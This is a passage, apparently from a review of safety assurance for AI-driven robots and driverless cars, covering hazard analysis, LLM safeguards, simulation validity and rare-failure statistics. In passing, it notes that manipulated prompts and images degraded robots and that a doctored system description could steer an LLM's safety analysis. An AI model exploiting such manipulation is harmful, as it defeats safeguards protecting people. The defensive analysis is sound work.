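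Engineers can also improve what the robot knows before it receives any command. Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning*, did this at NASA's Johnson Space Center and the University of Michigan. A red team looks for weaknesses in somebody else's plan. Here a simple chatbot questioned ChatGPT and one of the researchers about a model of the robot's world, made up of possible states and actions. Each round had three steps:

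1. The chatbot listed what could happen if the robot took each action in each state.
2. It listed what each action assumed, for example that a sample is within reach before the robot grasps it.
3. It asked broader questions, such as whether independent sources describe failures in this field, and the team revised the model.

After five rounds in each of eight settings, the researchers gave a standard planning program 400 tasks that included failures taken from outside documents. The program found a safe plan for 350, ranging from all 50 for household repairs to 32 out of 50 for a nuclear attack inspired by a film. In a longer trial about a team of robots on Mars, ChatGPT's suggestions began to repeat around the sixth round. This may mean that ChatGPT had reached the limit of what it could suggest, not that every hazard had been covered.

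### Checks during a task

A safe command can become dangerous while the robot carries it out, for instance if a child runs into the kitchen. For each task it authorises, SafeGate therefore writes a contract with three kinds of condition. An invariant must hold throughout the task, such as keeping a cup upright. A guard must hold before a particular action, such as confirming that the person taking the cup is an adult. An abort condition stops the robot immediately, for example if a child comes within a metre. A solver first checks the whole plan against the contract, and a monitor checks again before and after each action. Once the monitor stops the robot, the planning software cannot restart it.

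Stopping is sensible for a robot with a cup, but a car that stops in a fast lane creates another hazard. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) therefore tests whether a model can choose between recovering by itself and handing over to a person, as well as whether it accepts or refuses a task.

Sheetz and colleagues used the red team's findings to train a small model that picks the most useful response to a detected hazard. They tested its responses during a task in 12 trials with two NASA robots. One robot, in a mock lunar habitat, stopped when an astronaut entered its workspace and asked for help when a sample fell out of reach. It responded well in all seven of its trials. Valkyrie, a humanoid in a household setting, succeeded in three out of five. Both failures occurred because the robots identified some hazards by colour, and the lighting changed how the colours looked. Whenever a robot detected the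 hazard, it responded correctly, so better reasoning would not have prevented either failure.

A robot can complete a task unsafely. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) measured how 24 robot controllers behaved in existing simulated tasks and found that runs counted as successful could include unsafe behaviour, and that the controllers ranked differently on success than on safety. The benchmark also measures how severe each violation is, because with a limit of 200 newtons, a pass-or-fail score would treat a contact of 201 newtons the same as an impact of 500.

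### Can these models be trusted as safeguards?

Critics object that the models are too slow. Sotomi and colleagues' system took six seconds on average and sometimes 25. In six seconds, their robot would cover only about a metre and a half, but a car at 65 miles an hour would cover about 175 metres. The car would need another 85 metres to stop, so the system would have to capture a usable image of the cones from 260 metres away.

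Developers reply that the delay is shrinking. An earlier version of the same system took about 20 seconds, and the researchers cut this mainly by moving the heavy computation to external computers, which makes the robot depend on a network connection. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe a Google model that processes continuous video and works four times as fast as much larger models. In the company's tests, it stopped a humanoid robot when a person was near and let it resume once the area was clear. It also located key moments in a video with an average error of 0.96 seconds. That figure measures how accurately the model identifies when an event happened, not how fast it reacts, and a car at 65 miles an hour covers 28 metres in that time. Smaller models are faster, but Jindal and colleagues found that they generally judged risks less accurately. A better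 solution is to have simple software brake for anything solid in the way while a slower model interprets the scene farther ahead.

The models are also inconsistent. Obi and colleagues cite experiments in which manipulated prompts and images reduced the performance of robots by 19 to 30 percent. SafeGate addresses the inconsistency by leaving the final decision to fixed code, so the same list of hazards always leads to the same decision. But a language model still writes the list, and if it omits the child on one run, the code will authorise the coffee task. More reasoning time helped the models in ASIMOV-2.0, especially small ones, but it adds to the delay, and extra reasoning effort did not always reduce violations further in OpenAI's models.

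Finally, a safeguard that can stop or redirect a machine needs its own hazard analysis. Engineers could apply STPA to it as they would to the planner, since it might, for example, interrupt a lane change that the car should have completed. Someone might also alter a sign to make it fail. Sinha and colleagues add that a safeguard for a general-purpose robot may need knowledge as broad as the robot's, and would then be just as hard to test.

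Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* argues that no single safeguard has to be perfect. It compares semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others cover. But safeguards may fail together if the driving software and the model that checks it learned from similar pictures of cones. A simple rule that slows the car whenever its sensors detect a pedestrian beside a freeway would not depend on either one interpreting the cones correctly.

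## How complete hazard lists are

The case for analysis before release depends on whether analysts can find the important hazards while a machine is still a design. Nobody has a complete list of hazards to check a team's work against, so researchers mostly compare methods with each other. Teikari (2014) reported in *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, a review for the nuclear industry, that STPA had found faults that older methods had missed in some systems, but wanted more evidence from independent users.

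### Comparing the methods

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, knew of no earlier controlled experiment comparing STPA with fault trees and failure mode analysis. The closest was a case study in which Leveson's own team used STPA to identify hazards in an aircraft's wheel brakes that the aviation industry's recommended process had omitted.

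They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes, and the equipment that warns pilots of a possible collision. The students had two hours of training in a method and then two hours to agree on a list of software safety requirements, for example that the doors must stay shut while the train is moving. This produced three lists per method, with these averages:

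| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| Failure mode analysis | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

The differences in reported requirements were statistically significant. STPA produced 36 percent more requirements than failure mode analysis but took 23 percent longer, so the extra time may account for much of the increase.

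The reported shares of requirements add up to exactly 100 percent. The sum would be higher if two methods had found the same requirement and the researchers had counted it only once in the total. Either the lists had nothing in common, which is unlikely, or the researchers counted shared requirements more than once. The figures therefore compare the lengths of the lists, and a group could have raised its score by splitting one requirement into three. The total also leaves out any requirement that every group missed, so STPA's 44 percent is not a share of everything a safe system needs.

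Most of the students had little experience of safety analysis. The experiment is reasonable evidence that STPA helps beginners write longer and more varied lists in an afternoon. Experienced engineers with several months might get different results.

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, used experienced analysts, but only one for each method, to analyse a system that warns a driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. Failure mode analysis (FMEA) identified 21 hazards and STPA identified 22. Both methods found software errors as well as broken parts.

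The two lists were similar in length but differed in content. Together they contained 30 distinct hazards, and neither analyst found them all. Only the STPA list included unnecessary automatic braking, and only the failure mode list included a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking.

A single case like this can't establish which method is usually better, though it can disprove a general claim, such as that failure mode analysis cannot find software errors. The failure mode analyst had 20 years of experience in industry and the STPA analyst had five in research, so the results may reflect the people as much as the methods. Still, a developer with the resources for two analyses would have good reason to use both methods.

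### Google's experience

Google presents STPA as a way to "discover the unknown unknowns" in its software. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a pilot in which two Google engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. The engineers found defects and judged that an analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

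That is a small amount of work for a large benefit, but the engineers made the judgement after the incidents, when it is easier to recognise which defects were important. To prevent the incidents, an earlier team would have had to find the defects, prioritise them over other work and repair them correctly. The figure also needs to be compared with the total number of incidents, since preventing four out of five would be much more impressive than preventing four out of forty. And an internet service does not have to recognise a fallen cone in the rain, so success there is weak evidence about hazards that come from perception.

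*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes a 2021 incident in which a program that trims unused computing capacity received a figure for a critical service's usage that was far too low. The program calculated a smaller allowance, as designed. Google held the change for several weeks to allow objections, but the system never notified anyone, and the service went down. The article, published by the computing association USENIX, reports that later analyses each took some weeks of engineers' time and found hundreds of scenarios across Google's systems.

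A smaller example is better evidence, because the analysis came before the software existed. In Google's *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein describes a design for adding road closures to Google Maps. The program would compare the latest file of closures with the previous one and add any new closures. Everyone had approved the design, but a 90-minute STPA session found about three gaps in it. In one, the program tries to add a closure and fails. The next file also contains the closure, so the comparison shows nothing new and the program never tries again. A driverless car relying on the map would get no warning of that closure.

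The session found a real flaw that reviewers had missed, but nobody knows what the session itself missed. Results also depend on who runs the analysis. Google found it very difficult to teach people to draw a useful control structure in a two-day workshop, and particularly to teach them how much detail to include.

### Language models as analysts

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* calculates that a system with only 20 control actions could have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios leading to harm. Language models can draft lists of these quickly and have no stake in showing that a design is safe.

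The framework's developers tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on an aircraft braking system from the STPA handbook. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of the 50 unsafe control actions and 49 of the 50 scenarios it produced to be correct and useful. In earlier tests of other models, about half of the output or less was correct.

The judges seem to have applied a generous standard to the scenarios. The prompt included hazards from unrelated systems, and the judges accepted all 22 scenarios that concerned hazards like these. One described a satellite failing to collect scientific data, which is irrelevant to an aircraft's brakes. GPT-4o may also have learned from the handbook during training. The judges assessed only what the model wrote, so the test did not measure what it left out.

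In a separate task, GPT-4o recovered every connection between hazards and losses in the experts' handbook and found one they had missed. The handbook lists unnecessary exposure of a non-patient to radiation as a hazard and physical injury to a non-patient as a loss, but does not connect them.

Some models produce much longer lists than others. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same descriptions of an emergency braking system, a medical infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, while Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. Ordinary code made every model consider all four types of unsafe action for each command, but the model still had to describe the controllers and their commands. A developer who used only GPT-4o could not have told from its list that another model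 would produce about four times as many entries, although some of the extra ones may be trivial.

Tetteh and colleagues also applied STPA to their own tool, because a flawed safety analysis can itself lead to harm. The hazards included a report that goes out with unresolved errors and a doctored system description that steers the analysis. The researchers turned the results into 29 principles, 21 for the analysis that the tool writes and 8 for the machinery around it. They then had pairs of models analyse the tool and checked how many of the principles appeared in the output:

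| Models | Principles for the analysis, of 21 | Principles for the machinery, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 | 8 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 12 | 3 |

The gap suggests that tests of GPT-4o understate what stronger models can do. But the models had the principles in their instructions, and a program scored their output by searching for key words, so they could have raised their scores by copying. Copying can't be the whole explanation, since the weaker pair of models covered six of the eight machinery principles in a run without such instructions. An early trial suggested that the full set of principles improved coverage, but the effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the trial under fixed settings. A more serious problem is that they used STPA to derive the principles. A hazard that STPA tends to miss would be absent from both the models' output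 and the list used to mark it.

### Estimating what two teams missed

A developer can get a rough idea of what is missing by asking two teams to analyse the same design separately. Suppose that one team lists 40 hazards and the other 30, with 20 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all the hazards there are, its 30 must come from a total of 60:

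total ≈ 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60.

Together the teams found 50 different hazards, so about 10 have not been found. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

For the collision-avoidance system, this method gives a total of about 36 to 38 hazards, including six to eight that neither analyst listed. The total is a range because the overlap between the lists is hard to count. Sulaman and colleagues report 13 shared hazards, but their table matches 11 entries on the STPA list with 13 on the other, because some of the STPA entries are broader.

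The estimate assumes that the second team is no more likely to find a hazard the first team found than one the first team missed. In practice both teams will find the obvious hazards and struggle with the obscure ones. Suppose a design has 100 hazards. Each team has a 70 percent chance of finding each of 50 easy ones and a 10 percent chance of finding each of 50 hard ones. On average each team lists 40 hazards and they share 25, so the estimated total is 40 × 40 ÷ 25, or 64. The teams have found 55 between them and would conclude that about 9 remain, when the true number is 45.

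If no one on either team has seen a night-time lane closure, the hazards it creates will not affect the estimate. The analysts of the collision-avoidance system may have shared a blind spot like this. Neither listed any hazard that the researchers classed as human error, although the system begins by warning a driver, who might misunderstand the warning. Two language models trained on much the same text could also miss the same hazards.

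Other errors make the estimate too high. Teams that use different methods may find fewer hazards in common because they look in different places, and they may describe the same hazard in different words. An early version of Tetteh and colleagues' tool compared entries by their identifiers, so it reported total disagreement between models that used different names for the same controllers. If the two teams in the first example shared 20 hazards but a reviewer recognised only 10 of the matches, the estimated total would double to 120.

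Developers can check a hazard list against events on the road instead of a second team's list. Waymo compared its scenario database with 419 simulated collisions based on supervised drives and found that a quarter of the collisions were missing from the database. This check is more demanding than a second opinion from colleagues, because other drivers do not share the engineers' assumptions about what can happen.

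### The long tail of surprises

A developer with a log of events from the road can also estimate how often the next one will be new. The method, which goes back to the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good, is to divide the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of events. If a fleet has recorded 200 surprises and 30 of them are the only one of their type, the chance that the next surprise is of a new type is about

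30 ÷ 200 = 15 percent.

This is because, if we remove one of the log's 200 surprises at random, there is a 15 percent chance that none of the other 199 is like it. In that case, it would have been new to a developer who had only those 199.

This estimate is relevant to an argument Koopman has made for years. He says driverless cars face a long tail of surprises, each so rare that a developer may never see it twice, but together common enough to matter. If he is right, fixing them one at a time would make little difference. The two hypothetical fleets below each drive 10 million miles and encounter about 100 surprises, but one has a much longer tail than the other.

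| | Short tail | Long tail |
|---|---|---|
| Types of surprise that exist | 10 | 10,000 |
| How often each type occurs | Once per million miles | Once per billion miles |
| Types seen exactly once | None | About 99 |
| Chance that the next surprise is new | Almost zero | About 99% |
| Fall in surprises after repairing every type seen | Nearly 100% | About 1% |

The two fleets have the same number of surprises per mile, but the number of surprise types seen only once distinguishes them. The developer with the short tail can expect gradual release to work well. For the developer with the long tail, fixing each surprise as it appears would take billions of miles, and analysts would be unlikely to list all 10,000 oddities in advance.

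The estimate depends on how finely engineers sort events, since every lane closure is unique if they record the position of each cone. It also doesn't account for severity, so the one new type in the next hundred surprises could be fatal. If engineers stop counting the situations that used to cause a problem after they repair it, a type that would have recurred stays in the log as a single event and makes the tail look longer.

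The log must also come from the conditions the car will face next. A log from city streets can't show how many unexpected hazards the car will meet on a freeway. Koopman (2024) points out that operating environments change and that developers define them incompletely.

STPA separates a hazard from its causes, which partly addresses the long tail of rare situations. A team may list nearly all the hazards but few of the strange cone layouts that could cause them. A safeguard that does not depend on the cones, such as slowing down for people on foot beside a freeway, gives some protection even in layouts that nobody listed.

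## Whether simulated results hold in the physical world

A simulator can run a driverless car through 10,000 cone layouts overnight, including many that no analyst would have listed. Suppose the simulated car enters the closed lane in 40 of them and merges correctly in the rest. The developer must then decide how far to trust either result. Researchers have studied whether such results hold in the physical world by running the same scenes in simulation and on real machines, first with cars and more recently with robot arms.

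### Where the two can differ

Simulated sensors may detect objects more reliably than real ones, which have to cope with dirty cones and truck spray that varies from moment to moment. Waymo avoids part of this problem by using track recordings. Kusano and colleagues say that the results depend heavily on how realistic the sensor data are. Software speed also matters. Waymo's simulator gives each software module a running time that the module exceeds only 5 percent of the time on the road. When a module runs slower than that, the real car reacts later than the simulated one, and at 65 miles an hour it travels nearly 6 metres during a delay of 0.2 seconds.

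The simulator's physics may also be wrong. If the simulated car brakes at 6 metres per second squared but the real one manages only 5 on a damp road, the real car needs about 14 metres more to stop. For robots, contact is difficult to simulate. *VLPSA* (2026) tests a filter meant to keep a robot arm from hitting things, using the simulator MuJoCo. MuJoCo calculates contact using simplified shapes that can stick out beyond the visible object, so it may record a collision when nothing would have touched. The researchers accepted 89 percent of the recorded collisions as genuine when the robot ran without the filter, but only 41 percent when it ran with the filter. The raw count for the filtered robot was therefore more than double the number they accepted.

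How other people behave is harder to model than how tyres behave. Waymo's collision tests leave out what happens after the car has avoided the first hazard, such as whether another vehicle then hits it, because that would require estimating how other drivers behave.

Even a perfect simulation of every scene gives the wrong overall rate if the mix of scenes differs from that on real roads. Suppose a car enters 1 percent of closed lanes in the wet and none in the dry. If 2 percent of simulated closures are wet but 20 percent of real ones are, the car will enter one closed lane in 5,000 in simulation and one in 500 on the road.

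Track tests can expose errors in how a simulator models sensors and physics. They are much less help in checking whether simulated pedestrians behave realistically or whether the test scenes are representative, because dummies on a track also follow a script and engineers still choose the scenes.

### Seven simulated cases on a real track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) generated 1,294 simulated test cases in which a driverless car met a pedestrian. They chose seven, including safe, unsafe and marginal ones, and staged them in 23 runs on a track with a real car and a dummy.

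| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Safe | 15 | 1 | 14 |

One of the five repeated failures was a collision. The single false pass came from a marginal case in which the car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 metres on the track.

Fremont and colleagues trace the differences to the car's starting position, its dynamics, its sensor input and the timing of events. Such small differences matter most in marginal cases, where a short delay can determine whether the car reaches the crossing point before the pedestrian or at the same time. Scenarios that the car passes only narrowly in simulation therefore deserve more track time than those it passes comfortably.

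The samples are so small that, even if all the runs were independent, the true share of simulated failures that recur could be from about 24 to 91 percent, and the share of false passes could be as high as 32 percent. Several runs repeated the same case, which weakens the evidence further. The team also deliberately included marginal cases, so the rate of one false pass in 15 is not an estimate for the cases it tested only in simulation.

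### Larger comparisons with robots

A robot arm can repeat a short task hundreds of times, so there is far more physical evidence about robots. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,600 physical trials with eight versions of a Google DeepMind controller on a two-armed robot. They compared the results with those from simulated trials in Veo, Google's video generator, which they had trained to predict what the robot's four cameras would record. On five familiar tasks, the simulated results ranked the versions accurately.

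The researchers then changed the background, added soft toys as distractions, or asked the robot to handle an unfamiliar object. For the strongest version, the correlation between simulated and physical success across these conditions was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, but the simulated success rates were lower than the physical ones. Every version did badly with unfamiliar objects, which made the versions hard to tell apart.

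*RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 between its generated trials and a real-world leaderboard of eight controllers. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) found weaker correlations when it tested five controllers in three conventional simulators, with 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 physical ones. The average correlation between simulated and real rankings ranged from 0.40 to 0.70, depending on the simulator. Unfamiliar objects reduced performance most in the physical runs, but changes of layout reduced it most in one simulator, so a developer relying on that simulator would have worked on the wrong weakness.

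A good correlation between simulated and real results can also depend on one easy distinction. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm pick up objects, mostly toy kitchen items, from four starting positions, one of them harder than the rest. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.59, but about −0.05 without the hard position. The simulator could distinguish the hard position from the easier ones, but it did not usefully predict which objects would cause trouble within those easier positions.

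### The right order with the wrong rates

Correlation stays the same if every simulated result is too low by the same amount or the same factor. The invented figures below are for three versions of a car's software.

| Version | Closed lanes entered per 100,000 closures, in simulation | The same, on real roads |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 30 |
| B | 2 | 40 |
| C | 4 | 60 |

Each real figure is ten times the simulated one plus 20, so the correlation is exactly 1, and version A is the best in both columns. But if the developer's limit is five entries per 100,000 closures, all three versions pass in simulation and fail on the road. For a fleet that passes 1,000 closures a month, the simulation predicts that version A will enter a closed lane about once in eight years, but it would do so about every three months.

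Robot researchers often report a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation. For each controller, they look at the others that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it and take the largest difference in real success. They then average these differences across all controllers. The measure uses only the order of the simulated results, so it would also be perfect for the three versions of the car.

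A simulation can rank controllers correctly and still give the wrong failure rates. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) builds simulations automatically from videos of real scenes, and reports an average correlation of 0.911 between simulated and physical success rates over seven tasks. In one task, storing a marker pen, three controllers succeeded in 48, 60 and 32 percent of physical trials but in 4, 20 and 0 percent of simulated ones. The order is the same, and the correlation for those three pairs is about 0.91. A developer could use the simulation to pick the best controller, but would expect that controller to fail 80 percent of the time, when it failed in only 40 percent of physical trials.

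### Simulators that expect success

Veo and SimFoundry made the robots look worse than they were. Other simulators make robots look better than they are, which is more dangerous, so a developer can't apply one standard correction. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), simulated scores were slightly higher than real ones. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a robot that failed to lift a milk carton, while the world model's video showed a clean lift. The paper attributes the error to the training data, which consisted mostly of successful attempts.

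*GroundedDream* (2026) found that two world models overestimated success most for the weakest controllers, which made bad controllers look closer to good ones than they were. It measured this against a conventional simulator, which has errors of its own. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), training a world model on new failures reduced its optimism about success by 12.4 percentage points, but the model also gave lower scores to actions that worked.

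A simulator can predict the correct failure rate but be wrong about why the robot fails. *WorldFailBench* (2026) shows a robot failing as it puts an object down, although the world model had predicted that it would fail while carrying the object. An engineer who relied on the model would improve how the robot carries objects and leave the real fault unfixed.

### Unsafe behaviour

Most of these comparisons measure whether the robot finished its task, which is a poor guide to whether it hurt anybody. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) points out that a robot may place objects as accurately on real hardware as in simulation while exceeding its force limits.

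Choromanski and colleagues also used Veo to look for dangerous behaviour. When they told the simulated robot to grab a red block quickly, its gripper touched a person's hand. When they told it to close a laptop, it didn't first move a pair of scissors out of the way. Both behaviours happened again when the researchers rebuilt the scenes with props. This is good evidence that a simulator can find real hazards without endangering anyone, but two selected examples do not show how many simulated hazards would recur in the physical world, or how many real hazards the simulator missed.

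Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MANIGUARD*, measured how often unsafe behaviour occurred. They gave household tasks separate safety rules, such as not knocking anything over or not lifting a jar before closing it. They then compared 12 matched combinations of controller and conditions, with 30 simulated and 30 physical runs of each:

| Measure | Correlation between simulation and reality |
|---|---|
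| Task completed | 0.91 |
| Task completed safely | 0.88 |
| A safety rule broken | 0.09 |

The simulator ranked the controllers correctly by success in all four sets of conditions, and the same kinds of unsafe behaviour appeared on the real arm. But the simulated rate of violations was almost no use for predicting the real rate. Chance may explain part of this, because with 30 runs a violation rate of 20 percent has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which could hide modest differences between controllers.

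The violation rate depends on how often the robot touches anything and how often it then breaks a rule, and a simulator can get either wrong. In simulation, extra training raised the share of runs in which one controller touched objects from 41 to 84 percent, while the share of those runs with a violation fell from 54 to 21 percent. The overall violation rate therefore fell only from about 22 to 18 percent. If the real arm had touched objects less often than the simulated one, it could have broken fewer rules even if it was just as likely to break one after contact.

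### Checking a simulator on a closed course

In 2020 Waymo described restaging scenarios at a former air force base in California after its car had passed them in simulation. Passes are the right results to check, because a false pass is more dangerous than a false failure. Waymo gave no figures for how often the physical and simulated results agreed.

The 70 or so scenarios that Waymo repeats on a track before each driverless launch are a more formal check. Kusano and colleagues explain that the car runs the same software as in the simulator, and that a specialist sits at the wheel but lets it continue even if it is going to hit the dummy. The simulator passes if it meets two conditions:

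- It produces at least as many collisions as the track.
- In most runs, the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one at the same moment, which usually means that it has braked no earlier.

Both conditions sensibly favour a simulator that is too harsh. But Waymo has not published a case-by-case comparison, and the collision totals could match even if the collisions happened in different scenarios. The method works only with soft targets such as dummy pedestrians and cyclists, so it does not directly check conflicts with other vehicles, which make up about half of Waymo's scenarios. Kusano and colleagues add that dummy vehicles may not be able to reproduce everything needed to test heavy trucks on highways, so developers may have to rely more on fully synthetic scenes for those tests.

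Badithela and colleagues use physical trials to correct the simulator as well as to check it. They choose some scenes at random, run each one both ways, and calculate

estimated real score = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) in the paired trials.

If a robot scores 80 percent in simulation, but its real scores average 10 points lower than its simulated scores in the paired trials, the estimate is 70 percent. The method also gives a range for the true score. With 60 paired trials and a correlation of 0.72 between simulated and real scores, adding 700 simulated trials narrowed that range by 14 percent. Getting the same precision from physical trials alone would have required about a third more of them. When the correlation was close to zero, simulation did not reduce the number of physical trials needed. Adding more simulated trials also eventually stops helping,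 because the number of paired trials limits the precision of the correction.

### What a simulated failure or pass is worth

A developer can restage all 40 failures from the overnight search on a track. If failures recur as often as they did for Fremont and colleagues, about 25 will happen again, and engineers will have real faults to repair. The other 15 will still need an explanation, since the simulator may have been wrong or the real car may have avoided the failure by chance on that run.

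Restaging all 9,960 simulated passes on the track would take far too long. If 1 percent of them are wrong, the simulator missed about 100 dangerous layouts, four times as many as the track tests confirmed. Another night of simulation would not reveal those errors, because the simulator would repeat them. The team could restage 300 passes chosen at random. If the real car handled every one, the share of false passes would probably be below 1 percent, but there could still be nearly 100 dangerous layouts among the 9,960.

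The same problem affects the earlier safety case for the closed lane, which used 60,000 simulated closures without an entry to support a limit of one entry in 20,000 closures. If the simulator wrongly shows a successful merge at one closure in 1,000, the real rate is 20 times that limit.

People who want more work before release can use a simulated failure as a reason to keep a car out of the simulated conditions until somebody has checked the result, but not as proof that the real car would fail. Supporters of an early release cannot rely on simulated passes unless somebody has compared the simulator with reality in similar conditions. That comparison makes a pass stronger evidence, but a simulator that matches tests on a dry track with a pedestrian dummy at 30 miles an hour may still be wrong about cones in heavy rain at 65.

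## Whether rare harm can be measured before release

The direct way to measure how often a driverless car will hurt somebody is to drive it on real roads and count the injuries. Lists of hazards and simulators don't show this rate. But serious harm is rare even with human drivers, so a developer could test the car for years without a death and still not know whether it is safer than a person.

### Miles without a death

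Suppose that a car has the same small probability *F* of a fatal crash on every mile, whatever happened on the miles before. The probability that it drives *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. If this comes to 5 percent for a car exactly at the permitted limit, a clean run of *n* miles would be a surprise from any car at or above the limit. The developer can then claim with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is lower. Solving (1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

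*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3 ÷ *F*.

The earlier safety case for the closed lane uses this rule. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies it to the American traffic death rate of 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles. The rule then requires about 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

Injuries and crashes are more common, so they take fewer miles to measure:

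| To show with 95% confidence that | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, if none occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate is within 20% of the estimate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The car is better than people, if it is really 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

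The safety case for the closed lane claimed that at most one worker would be struck per million staffed closures. Testing that directly would take three million closures, or three billion miles if a car meets one every 1,000 miles. Direct testing works much better for modest targets. A farm vehicle in an empty field might be acceptable with one minor failure in 1,000 miles, and 3,000 miles without a failure would be enough to show that it meets that target.

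### Why a small improvement takes billions of miles

Suppose a driverless car causes 20 percent fewer deaths than human drivers. Over 5 billion miles, people would cause about 54 deaths on average and the car about 43. But a count that averages 43 typically varies by √43, or between 6 and 7, so the gap of 11 is just large enough to rule out luck. Half the time the car's count will be above its average, and the test will fail to show that the car is better. Raising the chance of success from 50 to 80 percent would take a test of 11 billion miles.

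If *H* is the human death rate and *λ* the car's, the distance is

*n* = *λ* × [(1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (*H* − *λ*)]².

The first number in the bracket sets the 95 percent confidence, and the second sets the 80 percent chance of success. Because the formula squares the gap between the two rates, halving the gap roughly quadruples the required distance. A car that was 5 percent better would need 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years of driving by the same hundred cars.

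Large improvements are easier to show. A car with 80 percent fewer deaths would need about 580 million miles for the same chance of showing the improvement. The human death rate also changes over time, which makes any comparison harder. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars became safer.

Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot prove an autonomous vehicle is safe before release by test-driving it. They recommend other kinds of testing, pilot studies before widespread use, and regulations that change as evidence arrives.

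### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers had reached this conclusion about aircraft computers more than 20 years earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed to fail on one ten-hour mission in a billion. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. Observing a single failure would take more than a million years on average with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

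A developer who repairs each fault and projects the improvement forward may still need an impractical amount of testing, because common faults show up early and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. Butler and Finelli made such a projection using data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 repairs, but the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found a milder slowdown in a military-style command system, where nearly 12 times as much testing made failures less than four times rarer. They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse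 one.

Developers also hoped to reduce failures by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the majority result. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will almost never fail together. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicted. A developer could measure how often versions fail together, but for a very reliable system that takes as long as testing the whole system. The same difficulty applies to a driverless car that uses one program to plan its route and another to check the plan.

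Rare harm is easier to measure in cars than in aircraft for two reasons. At 25 miles an hour, the death rate in human driving is about one per 3.7 million hours, a standard about 2,700 times less strict than the aircraft requirement. A fleet can also have thousands of cars, whereas Butler and Finelli thought that developers could rarely afford to test more than ten copies of an aircraft system. Waymo's *Safety Impact*, the company's public record of its crashes, reports 271.3 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts the total at 170.7 million at the end of 2025, so more than a third of the miles were driven in the first half of 2026. At that pace Waymo covers 275 million miles in a little over 16 months, but only because it has already released the cars.

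### Starting from earlier evidence

RAND's calculation uses none of what engineers knew about the car before it reached the road. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proposes a cautious way to do it. The developer states only, for example, that it is 90 percent confident the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. The method then assigns the other 10 percent to the worst case, a car very slightly more dangerous than a human driver, because a road test is least likely to expose that kind of unsafe car.

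Let *G* be the death rate of the good car and *H* the human rate. After *n* miles without a death,

new odds that the car is good = old odds × e^(*n*(*H* − *G*)).

Confidence of 95 percent means odds of 19 to 1. A developer who starts at 90 percent has odds of 9 to 1, so the road test only has to slightly more than double them. The table shows how the required test distance changes with the starting confidence. Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10 and 90 percent, and the others follow from the same formula.

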